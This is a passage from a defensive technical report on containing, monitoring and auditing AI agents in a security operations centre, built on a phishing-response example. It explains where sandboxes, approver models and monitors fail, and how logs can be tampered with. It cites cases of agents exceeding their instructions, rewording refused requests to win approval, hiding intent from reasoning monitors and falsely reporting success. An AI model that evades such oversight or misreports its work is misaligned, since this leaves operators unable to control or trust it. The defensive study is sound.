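A search of material published up to December 2026 found no independent test of Sentry or its speed. Hardwareluxx's *Neue Hardware-Sicherheit soll KI-Agenten kontrollieren* also says it remains an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise harmful behaviour.

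Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes NVIDIA's own test of OpenShell, nine hours of sessions in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the policy changes they proposed and wrongly approved one that would have given write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. The result supports having two checks, but the proposal was malformed, so the test doesn't show whether OpenShell would have caught a well-formed proposal that the reviewer approved by mistake.

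The search found only one outside test, and it covers an early version. *Decision Coverage Report* (2026), by the little-known evaluator ConstantX, covers NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that runs an agent inside OpenShell. In March 2026, ConstantX gave the agent 19 harmful tasks six times each. None of the 114 runs broke containment, but this was only partly due to the sandbox.

| What prevented the harm | Runs | Share |
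|---|---|---|
| The model refused the task | 60 | 52.6% |
| The sandbox or operating system blocked it | 33 | 28.9% |
| Unclear from the output | 21 | 18.4% |

In one task, the agent read a file of dummy passwords and summarised them but declined to send them out, and no run tested whether the network barrier worked. A less cautious model, or one controlled by a prompt injection, might have tried to send them. The sandbox blocked attempts to reach forbidden files but didn't log them, so a SOC that relied on those logs wouldn't have known that its agent was trying to get out of the sandbox. ConstantX used single prompts instead of a persistent attacker, and NVIDIA has since changed OpenShell.

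A SOC can add an outer layer before there is better evidence on Sentry. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends starting with a separate virtual machine for each user's agents, with outgoing connections blocked by default, and adding OpenShell inside it later. A virtual machine is a weaker barrier than separate hardware, but an agent that escapes from OpenShell would still have to break out of the virtual machine.

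### Harm through a permitted route

Isolation can't close every route, because an agent needs some of them to do its job. The phishing agent has to write to the ticketing system. If an outside contractor can read the tickets, the agent could leak the login records by pasting them into a comment. OpenShell's network rule would allow this because the ticketing system is a permitted destination. A tighter rule could restrict the kinds of request the agent makes there, but it would still have to allow comments, which are part of the agent's work. NVIDIA warns in its guide that every permitted destination is a possible path for leaking data.

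The same problem arises when an agent disables the wrong account. The agent sends a valid command to a system it is allowed to use, so there is no clear basis for a sandbox or a separate processor to block it. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the misuse of authorised services from their design's guarantees. Isolation also doesn't correct false information the agent relies on. Trend Micro, a security company, criticised NemoClaw for having no defence against false information in an agent's long-term memory, which might affect a decision a month later.

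The operator also has to write the policy correctly, and some of the defaults in NVIDIA's guide make that harder than it looks:

- If the policy lists a destination but not the type of traffic, OpenShell checks where the connection goes and doesn't look at individual requests.
- If the policy does include rules for individual requests, OpenShell at first only logs violations. The "read only" rule in the phishing policy wouldn't stop the agent from writing until the operator switched it to blocking.
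- If the machine's kernel doesn't support file restrictions, the sandbox starts without them and raises a warning.

NVIDIA recommends logging before blocking so that a bad rule doesn't break the agent's work, and Kaptein and colleagues give similar advice. But a team could test a policy, see the expected entries in the log and forget to turn on blocking.

The policy prover can catch some mistakes. If the operator states that the agent must never change a server's settings, the prover can look for an action the policy allows that would break this limit. But it can't identify a limit the operator forgot to state, and Sterling's invariants have the same weakness.

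Adding Sentry helps with policy mistakes only if its rules differ from OpenShell's. Both can use the same policy engine, Open Policy Agent, so a busy operator might well copy the rules from one to the other. An agent that escaped from the sandbox would still face the hardware barrier, but both layers would let it reach any website the copied rules allowed by mistake.

### Emergency shutdown

When an agent misbehaves, the SOC can cut it off in several ways, and each leaves something running.

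| What the SOC does | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revokes the agent's credentials | New requests to the company's systems | Work inside the sandbox |
| Cuts off the model | New decisions | Scripts that are already running |
| Blocks the network | Contact with other systems | Scripts inside the sandbox |
| Destroys the sandbox | The agent and its scripts | Nothing in the sandbox, though the SOC may lose evidence |

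None of these cancels a command that another system has already accepted. If the mail system has started deleting a message from forty mailboxes, it will probably finish even if the agent no longer exists.

In OpenShell, operators can tighten network rules while the agent runs, but they must destroy and recreate the sandbox to change its file or process limits. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* reports that, according to NVIDIA, a partner product from ServiceNow can withdraw an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds.

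How quickly someone notices the problem matters more than whether the shutdown takes seconds or milliseconds. Suppose the phishing agent wrongly disables an account every five seconds and an analyst notices after a minute, when 12 accounts are already disabled. A shutdown that takes ten seconds lets the agent disable two more, which an instant shutdown would prevent. Noticing the problem 30 seconds earlier would have kept six accounts from being disabled.

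Stopping an agent halfway through a response can also help the attacker. Suppose the agent has isolated the employee's laptop and is about to disable her account when the SOC shuts it down. The attacker is using the stolen password on another computer and stays signed in. The employee's laptop is offline, so she may not see any warning emails. The ticket still reads "in progress", so analysts assume the agent is dealing with it.

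To avoid this, the harness or the checking service should record each step in the ticketing system as the agent completes it. A shutdown should automatically return the agent's open tickets to analysts, with the unfinished steps marked. This handover can't depend on the agent, because a quarantine may cut it off without warning and a compromised agent might give a false account of its work. For urgent steps, such as disabling an account that an attacker is using, an ordinary playbook can take over until an analyst is free.

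The SOC should also decide in advance how abruptly to stop an agent. If the agent is only making mistakes, it can usually finish its current action and then pause. If it has escaped from its sandbox or is following an attacker's instructions, the SOC should cut it off immediately, even if that leaves the incident response half-finished.

Attackers can also exploit automatic shutdown. If one attempt to reach a forbidden website triggers a quarantine, an attacker could take the SOC's agent out of service just before the real attack by sending an email that provokes the attempt. For a single attempt from inside an intact sandbox, blocking the connection and alerting an analyst is enough. Signs that the agent has left the sandbox justify an automatic quarantine, even at the risk of a false alarm, because by then the agent may be able to interfere with the software that would otherwise stop it.

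## What can monitoring detect, and what does it miss?

Permission checks and sandboxes let some harmful actions through, such as a valid command to disable the wrong account. Monitoring has to catch these by collecting signals about what the agent does and choosing which to show an analyst.

### Five signals

Some monitoring signals are closer to the agent's actions than others. Suppose the phishing agent disables the finance employee's account, and the SOC stores its records where the agent can't edit them.

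| Signal | In the phishing case | Can the agent shape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | "The foreign login suggests a stolen password" | Yes, because the model writes it |
| Tool calls | A request to disable her account | Partly, because the model chooses the calls but the harness records them |
| System logs | The programs that ran on the agent's machine | Mostly not, unless it takes over the machine |
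| Network traffic | A connection to the sign-in system | It chooses where to connect, but can't erase the record |
| Effects on other systems | Her account changes to "disabled" | It causes the change, but can't hide it without access to that system |

Signals recorded close to the agent arrive early and give some evidence of its purpose. Those recorded further away are harder to fake, but the employee is already locked out by the time the sign-in system records the change. Neither kind of signal is enough alone. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that a firewall can't detect the intent of a message from an agent to a tool, while a safety filter on the model can't detect what the tool does next.

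### How reliable is stated reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the phishing agent writes that it will disable all forty accounts, a monitor can raise an alarm before it disables the first one. Sometimes the reasoning is the only sign of a problem, because each action looks harmless without it.

But the model also generates the reasoning, and may leave out whatever led to the action. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and treats such monitoring as one layer among several.

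An agent's reports on its own work can also miss failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, against 44.9% for the weaker agent's. But the stronger agent never reported failure, although it failed 71 tasks, while the weaker one reported failure 142 times.

I would therefore look at a case when the agent's reasoning is alarming, but give reassuring reasoning almost no weight as evidence that the case is fine. If the phishing agent writes "attacker locked out" in the ticket, an analyst can check that claim against the sign-in system.

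### Collecting a trace and joining it to security logs

The harness usually builds a trace out of spans. A span is a record of one operation, such as a model call or a log search, with its start time, end time and details. All the spans from one run share a trace identifier. Here is a simplified timeline for the phishing case, with records from other systems added:

```
time      source          trace   event
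10:02:11  harness         7f3a    agent reads ticket 4182
10:02:19  harness         7f3a    agent searches login records
10:02:40  policy service  7f3a    allows "disable account fin-07"
10:02:41  sign-in system  none    phishing-agent disabled fin-07
```

The sign-in system in this example doesn't store trace identifiers, so the SOC has to match the last line by the agent's identity, the account and the time. Matching is easy if the agent has its own identity and nearly impossible if it shares an analyst's login. *MCP and the Agentic SOC* recommends connecting logins, queries, tool calls, policy decisions and approvals with one session or trace identifier. The advice is sound, though its author, Baez, writes for Splunk, which sells the software that would store these records.

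Joined records are also useful when they disagree. If the sign-in system shows that the phishing agent disabled an account and no trace contains that request, either the agent found another route or someone else is using its credential. The SOC can spot this mismatch without working out what the agent intended.

Joining records is easier when every framework names things the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for standardizing software records, is developing shared names for generative AI. According to Greptime (2026), recent versions added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, and then a span (a record of one operation) for retrieving stored information. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found that, as of 21 August, the repository still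 labelled them "Development" and had no official release.

A SOC can use the conventions now, but they will probably change. One version replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A detection rule that looked for the old field would stop matching after the update, and analysts could take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong.

### What the trace leaves out

An agent may retrieve facts from its memory with a tool call, or the framework may insert them into the prompt automatically. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a rule that flags an agent for retrieving something from memory and then sending information out. When GPT-4.1 retrieved the planted information with a tool call, the rule flagged all 39 successful attacks. When the framework inserted it, the rule flagged none of 57. This follows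 from the rule's design, since it detects only retrievals made by tool call, but a SOC that logs only tool calls would have the same gap. OpenTelemetry's retrieval span could close that gap if the framework's developers record the span when memory is inserted.

Privacy creates another gap. Investigators often need the text of prompts and answers, but OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, notes that standard conventions are designed not to capture such sensitive data by default. In the phishing case, that text would include the employee's email.

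Detection is much worse without the text of tool inputs and responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on recorded agent sessions and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With only tool names, response lengths and a numeric code for each call's inputs, the detector scored 0.64. With the text of inputs and responses, the same type of detector scored 0.917. A SOC that wants useful detection probably has to store this text, restrict who can read it and delete it on a schedule.

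### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alarm when the trace matches a pattern that someone defined in advance, such as two disabled accounts on one ticket. It takes little compute, and an analyst can see why it fired. It works well only if people can foresee the harmful pattern and legitimate work rarely produces it.

Legitimate work often produces the pattern that Leong's memory rule looks for, because agents routinely look things up and then send messages. The rule fired on 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, depending on which of 13 models ran the agent. The pattern is a step in the attack, but its presence does not indicate that an attack is happening. Leong recommended the rule as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper, then withdrew that recommendation. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a similar result for formal monitors, which check recorded traces against precisely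 stated rules. They caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

Tuning a rule trades missed cases against false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned rules from a coding agent's past runs, such as how often a failing agent repeats the same steps. At a strict setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failed runs. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper suggests using the strict setting to reset an agent automatically and the looser one to alert a person. These were ordinary failures, though, which are far more common than attacks and aren't disguised as normal behavior.

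### Deviation from a baseline

A baseline monitor learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it. The phishing agent might usually run six to twelve searches on a ticket, so sixty would stand out even without a rule about searches. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the stable parts of an agent's work and checks new traces against them. It beat five general-purpose language models at spotting anomalies on a benchmark its developers built.

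The method assumes that normal behaviour is stable and that the agent performed well in the runs used to learn the baseline. A new model or a redesigned harness changes what is normal, so the SOC needs a new baseline when it knows least about the agent. Repeated errors also become part of the baseline. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested routinely closed real attacks after an empty search, and a monitor trained on those runs would treat each wrong closure as normal.

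If a SOC has examples of attacks, it can train a detector on those as well, as Zavrak did with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The best detector caught 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless sessions. On another dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64% of attacks and flagged 27% of harmless sessions. Even the better result may overstate the detector's accuracy, because all the attacks targeted one model while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise that model's style. The detector also works only after a session ends, which is too late to save an account.

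Zavrak found that using the same tasks for training and testing is a common way to inflate a detector's score. This overlap raised the score of the detector without text from 0.64 to 0.898, since the detector could learn which tools went with which task. A SOC reviewing a vendor's figures should ask whether the detector was tested on tasks it had never seen.

### A second model that reads the trace

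A language model can also judge another agent's work. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a specialised model that reviews the agent's steps so far and halts it before the next one if it finds an anomaly. This approach can catch problems that no rule covers, but it depends on the reviewing model being able to work out what the owner wanted and not being misled by anything in the trace.

Anthropic addresses the risk of misleading text by withholding most of the trace from Claude Code's automated approver. The approver receives what the user wrote and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain a prompt injection. Including the explanations and results made the approver worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. By contrast, Secure Agentics' open-source monitor, *Adrian*,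 also reads the agent's reasoning. The company cites research from OpenAI and DeepMind in which this raised detection accuracy by about 35%, but that figure doesn't come from a test of Adrian. The two designs catch different things, so a SOC that has the resources for both could run them separately.

Anthropic's approver has two stages. The first, a quick filter, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped. The second, a slower check of everything the filter blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to the 17% that Resilient Cyber reported. Only 52 real cases were available, so the miss rates are rough. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A similar approver in a SOC might treat "deal with this phishing email" as permission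 to purge forty mailboxes.

More context can help the approver catch attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave it facts such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A harsher test gave much worse results, according to a summary by BestHub. The testers varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, the system let through 81% of those it should have blocked and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. This was partly because 93 actions never reached the approver, since Claude Code allows some types of action without its review. Among the other 160, the approver still missed 70.3% of the bad ones. Another Claude model did most of the grading, and the summary is second-hand, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. Still, the gap between 17% and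 81% suggests that the miss rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another.

A model that can answer questions about attacks may still fail to distinguish an attack from harmless activity. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) trained a model on 80,851 security examples and about 35,000 synthetic traces. The model answered 74% of questions about agent security correctly, but it labelled two-thirds of harmless workflows as malicious. The paper attributes these false alarms to the mix of training data, and changing the prompt didn't fix them.

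### Valid credentials and decoys

Intrusion detection often looks for something that doesn't belong, such as an unknown program or a login from a strange place. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions or exceeds its scope shows neither sign, because it uses its own credential and an approved tool on its usual machine. Disabling an account leaves the same kind of record whether or not the action was justified.

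Small changes are particularly hard to detect. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87% of attacks that altered both tool inputs and responses, but only 37% of those that altered just the inputs. Changing one account name in a request barely changes the text. Checking the destination doesn't solve the problem either. Leong's recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and still flagged 45% of them when it also required the memory pattern.

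A decoy avoids some of this difficulty because no legitimate task should involve it. Security teams have long planted fake passwords and files, called honeytokens, and treated any access as a strong sign of an intruder. In Security Management, Tidwell proposes the same for agents, such as fake design specifications in engineering databases and project folders that employees can't see but an agent searching outside its task would find. A SOC could plant a fake administrator password near the phishing agent's case files. Any attempt to sign in with it should trigger an immediate investigation.

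Merely reading a decoy is weaker evidence against an agent than against a person, since agents search widely and may open a file because it contains a matching word. Decoys also have to look real. *PHANTOM* (2026) generates decoys that match an organisation's naming habits. Three simulated scanners flagged 13% of these as fake, compared with 39.1% of template-based decoys. A decoy catches only an agent that strays into it, so it may miss one that disables the wrong employee's account.

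### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. Reviewing a day's alarms at three minutes each would take about 50 hours.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

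pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, t the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the false-alarm rate. When harm is this rare, f matters far more than t. A perfect catch rate would add half a true alarm a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones, and about 9% of alarms would then be real.

Actual detectors have worse false-alarm rates than the invented one. Anthropic's approver, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, would wrongly block about 4,000 of the million actions, although in Claude Code the agent usually tries another way. If 1% of sessions were attacks, about one in nine alarms from Zavrak's best detector would be real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, which looks good. With 2% of runs under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts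 for each true one. If 0.1% of runs were under attack, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. People who read whole transcripts have the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) calculates that if 1% of the work were sabotaged, only 1.6% of its human auditors' flags would be real.

Test results can hide this. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of flags were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures, a share the paper says no real deployment would match. The paper advises teams to set the threshold by how many alerts they can handle. In the example above, a SOC that can review 50 alerts a day would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%. It should then measure how many harmful actions the monitor still catches at that setting.

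### What a second signal adds

The SOC could add a second monitor with the same accuracy and alert an analyst only when both flag an action. If the two monitors' errors were unrelated, both would flag about 9 of the 10 harmful actions and only one harmless action a day, so about 90% of alarms would be real.

That depends almost entirely on how often the two monitors raise the same false alarm. The table assumes they still agree on 9 harmful actions a day.

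| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the other repeats | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (unrelated errors) | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10 | 47% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 500 | 1.8% |

Even a 10% overlap removes most of the benefit. Real monitors probably overlap more than that, because the same unusual but harmless event can set off both monitors. During a large phishing campaign, the agent legitimately runs more searches, reads more data and works at odd hours. Baez suggests adding such weak signals into one risk score, but that score would rise on a busy day even if nothing were wrong. Monitors that read the same trace also miss anything the harness failed to record.

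*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found no gain from pairing detectors to catch agents as they gave in to pressure to leak information. The best single detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. With a limit of one wrongly halted run in twenty, it caught 10 of 38 leaking runs. The best pair of detectors caught 9.

A SOC's signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different places and measure different things. The SOC could compare the phishing agent's trace with the sign-in system's records, or add a decoy password unconnected to either. The employee may be the most independent signal, because she will call the help desk when she can't sign in and she knows whether she is on holiday.

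## What must be recorded for an agent's actions to be audited?

Suppose the finance employee calls the help desk because her laptop has lost its network connection. The SOC has to work out what the agent did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. Monitoring data may not be enough, because teams collect it to catch problems quickly and often leave out details that would settle a dispute weeks later.

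*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the agent complied with policy and assign responsibility if it didn't. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce and keep enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is reconstructing and judging events from that evidence. Even with excellent auditors, a SOC may be unable to hold anyone accountable if its software didn't record who approved the agent's actions.

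### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues describe the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is the finding ("comply" or "violate"), r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record needs in the phishing case |
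|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The isolation command, the laptop's name and the endpoint system's reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and the wait for approval |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | The approval, its target and time, and the rule in force |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the command back through the agent to the analyst who assigned the ticket |
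| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

A log can record every action and still omit details an auditor needs, such as which laptop the agent isolated. Suppose an auditor needs the tool, time, target and result of each tool call, but the log gives only the tool and time for each of the agent's ten calls. Its coverage (the share of actions it records) would be 100%, but its fidelity (the average share of the necessary fields it keeps) would be 50%.

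Context can change what an action means. Suppose an analyst refuses an agent's request to isolate a laptop, and the agent then rewords its reasons and gets approval. If the log contains only the second request, the isolation looks routine. When a log shows no refusal, an auditor also can't tell whether there was none or the system failed to record it. Marking the start and end of each phase would help.

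The record of who was responsible is often lost when one agent hands work to another. If the phishing agent passes the isolation task to a separate response agent, the endpoint system may log only the response agent's name. Nian and colleagues count an action as fully attributed only if an auditor can recover the whole chain of handoffs.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the policy decision, the human approval, the command that ran and its effect. Other fields cover the data the agent used, its software versions and any delegation. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search of the policy field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, and a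 SOC with a well-organised SIEM would probably gain less from this format.

Nian and colleagues derive their five conditions from the parts of the verdict but don't formally prove that the five are enough. They also don't say how much coverage or fidelity a SOC needs. A sensible threshold would be higher for isolating a server than for searching one employee's login records.

### When a rule can't be decided

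An auditor who checks a rule against the record can reach three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the question. Take the rule "isolation requires prior approval" and this log:

```
10:02:19  search login records   fin-07
10:02:40  isolate laptop         FIN-114
10:02:41  result: isolated       FIN-114
```

The log has no field for approvals, so it would look the same whether or not an analyst clicked "approve" at 10:02:35. Adding more entries in this format wouldn't show whether anyone had approved.

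Nian and colleagues state this generally as Proposition 1. Let F(π) be the set of fields that an auditor needs to check rule π, and let F̂(sᵢ) be the fields about step sᵢ that survive in the record. The auditor can decide the rule only if

F(π) ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps that could bear on the rule, including any approval steps. If one necessary field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the union, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. The researchers admit that this is "not a deep result", since it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful because a SOC can apply it before the agent runs, by comparing each rule with the fields in its log.

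In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that treats a missing approval as a violation. They replayed recorded agent runs from AgentDojo and checked them against rules such as "an irreversible action needs an earlier approval". The recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. It caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, the false-alarm rate cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. On banking tasks, where ordinary work includes payments, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

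A field also has to come from a reliable source. In the same study, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of data sources in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. In the phishing case, the harness should therefore fill in the source of each piece of evidence itself and never copy that source from the email.

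The auditor also needs to know which version of the rules applied. Kaptein and colleagues advise recording the version with each decision, and AgentBound, from Kaul and colleagues, includes it in a signed receipt for each action.

### Four levels of integrity

An approval in the log proves little if someone could have added it afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes on four levels.

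| Level | How it works | If someone adds a false approval to an old entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | People with access can edit entries freely | Nobody can tell from the log |
| 1: append-only | The storage system accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion or reordering | The log contains no mathematical evidence of the change |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's fingerprint depends on the previous one | The check fails, unless the person recalculates the rest of the chain |
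| 3: signed | A private key signs entries or batches | Outsiders can detect the change with the public key |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a function calculates from data of any length. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

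Here eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function. In a toy version, a number stands for the text of each entry, h₀ = 0, and H gives the last three digits of 31 × hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ.

| Entry | Text | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to isolate FIN-114 | 417 | 31 × 0 + 417 = 417 | 417 |
| 2 | Analyst refuses | 208 | 31 × 417 + 208 = 13,135 | 135 |
| 3 | Agent isolates FIN-114 | 935 | 31 × 135 + 935 = 5,120 | 120 |

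If someone later changes entry 2 to "Analyst approves", which has the number 641, the calculation gives 13,568. The hash should then be 568, but the log still contains 135, so the check fails. If the person replaces 135 with 568, the check fails at entry 3 instead, where the calculation gives 543 rather than 120. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later hash.

The toy function is easy to cheat, since an entry with the number 1,208 would also produce 135. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so searching for such a match is infeasible.

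### What a hash chain can't show

Whoever controls the log can easily recalculate the whole chain. The altered chain 417, 568, 543 passes every check, and only someone who had recorded the original final hash, 120, could prove that it changed. The SOC therefore has to sign the latest hash or give a copy to someone else, such as another department or a timestamping service. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, does this at regular intervals. A longer interval lets an attacker rewrite more recent history unnoticed, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests doing it after every privileged action in high-risk settings. For the phishing agent, that would mean after each isolation or disabled account.

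Signing a log doesn't stop the person who holds the key from changing it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) makes this point about its own log, whose signing keys are kept away from the agent. If one SOC manager controls both the log and the signing key, that manager can rewrite the record and sign it again.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is another problem, because the remaining chain is still valid. Without entry 3, the toy chain ends at 135 and passes the check, but the record of the isolation is gone. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) found this weakness in a test of its own log. The check caught altered entries and forged signatures but not missing final entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, passes its check even when it is empty.

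Bindschaedler and colleagues tested tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry. This 90% detection rate is not reassuring, because attackers choose what to delete and may well want to remove the latest entry. Adding a separate hash for each batch of 100 events caught tampering at all ten positions. However, if an attacker takes over the machine and then cuts entries from the log, detecting the cut still requires a copy stored elsewhere.

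The researchers also created two conflicting versions of one log, each with a valid hash chain. They could detect the conflict only by comparing the versions with hashes stored outside the system, in this case on a public blockchain. They estimate that storing the hashes there costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. That may be worth paying when two companies are in dispute and have no third party they both trust. For internal audits, the researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

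A SOC should use both write-once storage and a hash chain, because the four levels don't fully build on one another. A plain hash chain doesn't reveal that someone has deleted the last entry, but an append-only log prevents the deletion.

The chain cannot reveal events that were never added to it. If the agent isolates the laptop through a connection that the recorder doesn't cover, the log will still be valid but will omit the isolation. An attacker who takes over the recorder can also add false entries, which the chain will protect along with the true ones. The SOC needs an independent record to compare with the log, such as the endpoint system's own list of isolated machines.

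### The evidence that auditing is practical

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies, each using a tool that they built.

To show that current agents are hard to audit, researchers scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. This evidence is indirect because the scan found security flaws rather than missing log fields, but the researchers reason that a project without basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the scanner reported 680 problems in another agent, OpenClaw, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probably false.

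*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall and audit layer that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes at least a second to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

The tool also blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks, so this is weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. The timing is more convincing because other systems add similarly short delays. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder takes about 48 microseconds per event, and the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* take about 174 microseconds per request. Scanning the call and sending it to the checking service therefore probably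 take up most of the 8.3 milliseconds.

The third study examines what an auditor can recover without logs. Each agent's text contains a hidden statistical pattern that someone with the key can use to identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82–87% of the text. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5–24.5% on attribution by agent, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. If the score simply counts correct answers, this is a poor result, because guessing among four agents would be right 25% of the time.

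The method works only if the SOC has added the pattern beforehand. In the phishing case, it might reveal which agent wrote a misleading sentence in the ticket, but it couldn't show whether anyone approved the isolation.

The researchers haven't yet audited a deployed system from start to finish, and they tested no commercial agents. Their Auditability Card is more immediately useful. It lists six questions for anyone who offers an agent, which a SOC could put to a vendor before buying. Five correspond to the conditions above, and the sixth is about what happens if logs are missing. AEGIS has no built-in way to recover in that case.

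### Auditing runs that last for days

An agent handling a large phishing campaign could work for a week, and the model's context can't hold everything from that time. The harness therefore summarises old messages, saves facts to memory and reloads them later. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that critical failures happen during these steps, which ordinary logs of prompts and tool calls don't cover.

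Suppose an analyst tells the agent on Monday not to isolate payroll machines before Friday. On Tuesday, the harness shortens the conversation into a summary that omits this instruction. On Wednesday, the agent isolates FIN-114. A log of tool calls would show the isolation but not the loss of the instruction, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints.

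Memory can distort evidence in a similar way. In another cited study, merging stored memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. An agent investigating phishing might save "the sender claims this laptop is infected" and later retrieve "this laptop is infected".

Returning an agent to an earlier point in a run may not undo everything either. The harness can restore the agent's files and messages while the server running the model keeps some working state from the abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases from a third study, this leftover state changed a later decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt.

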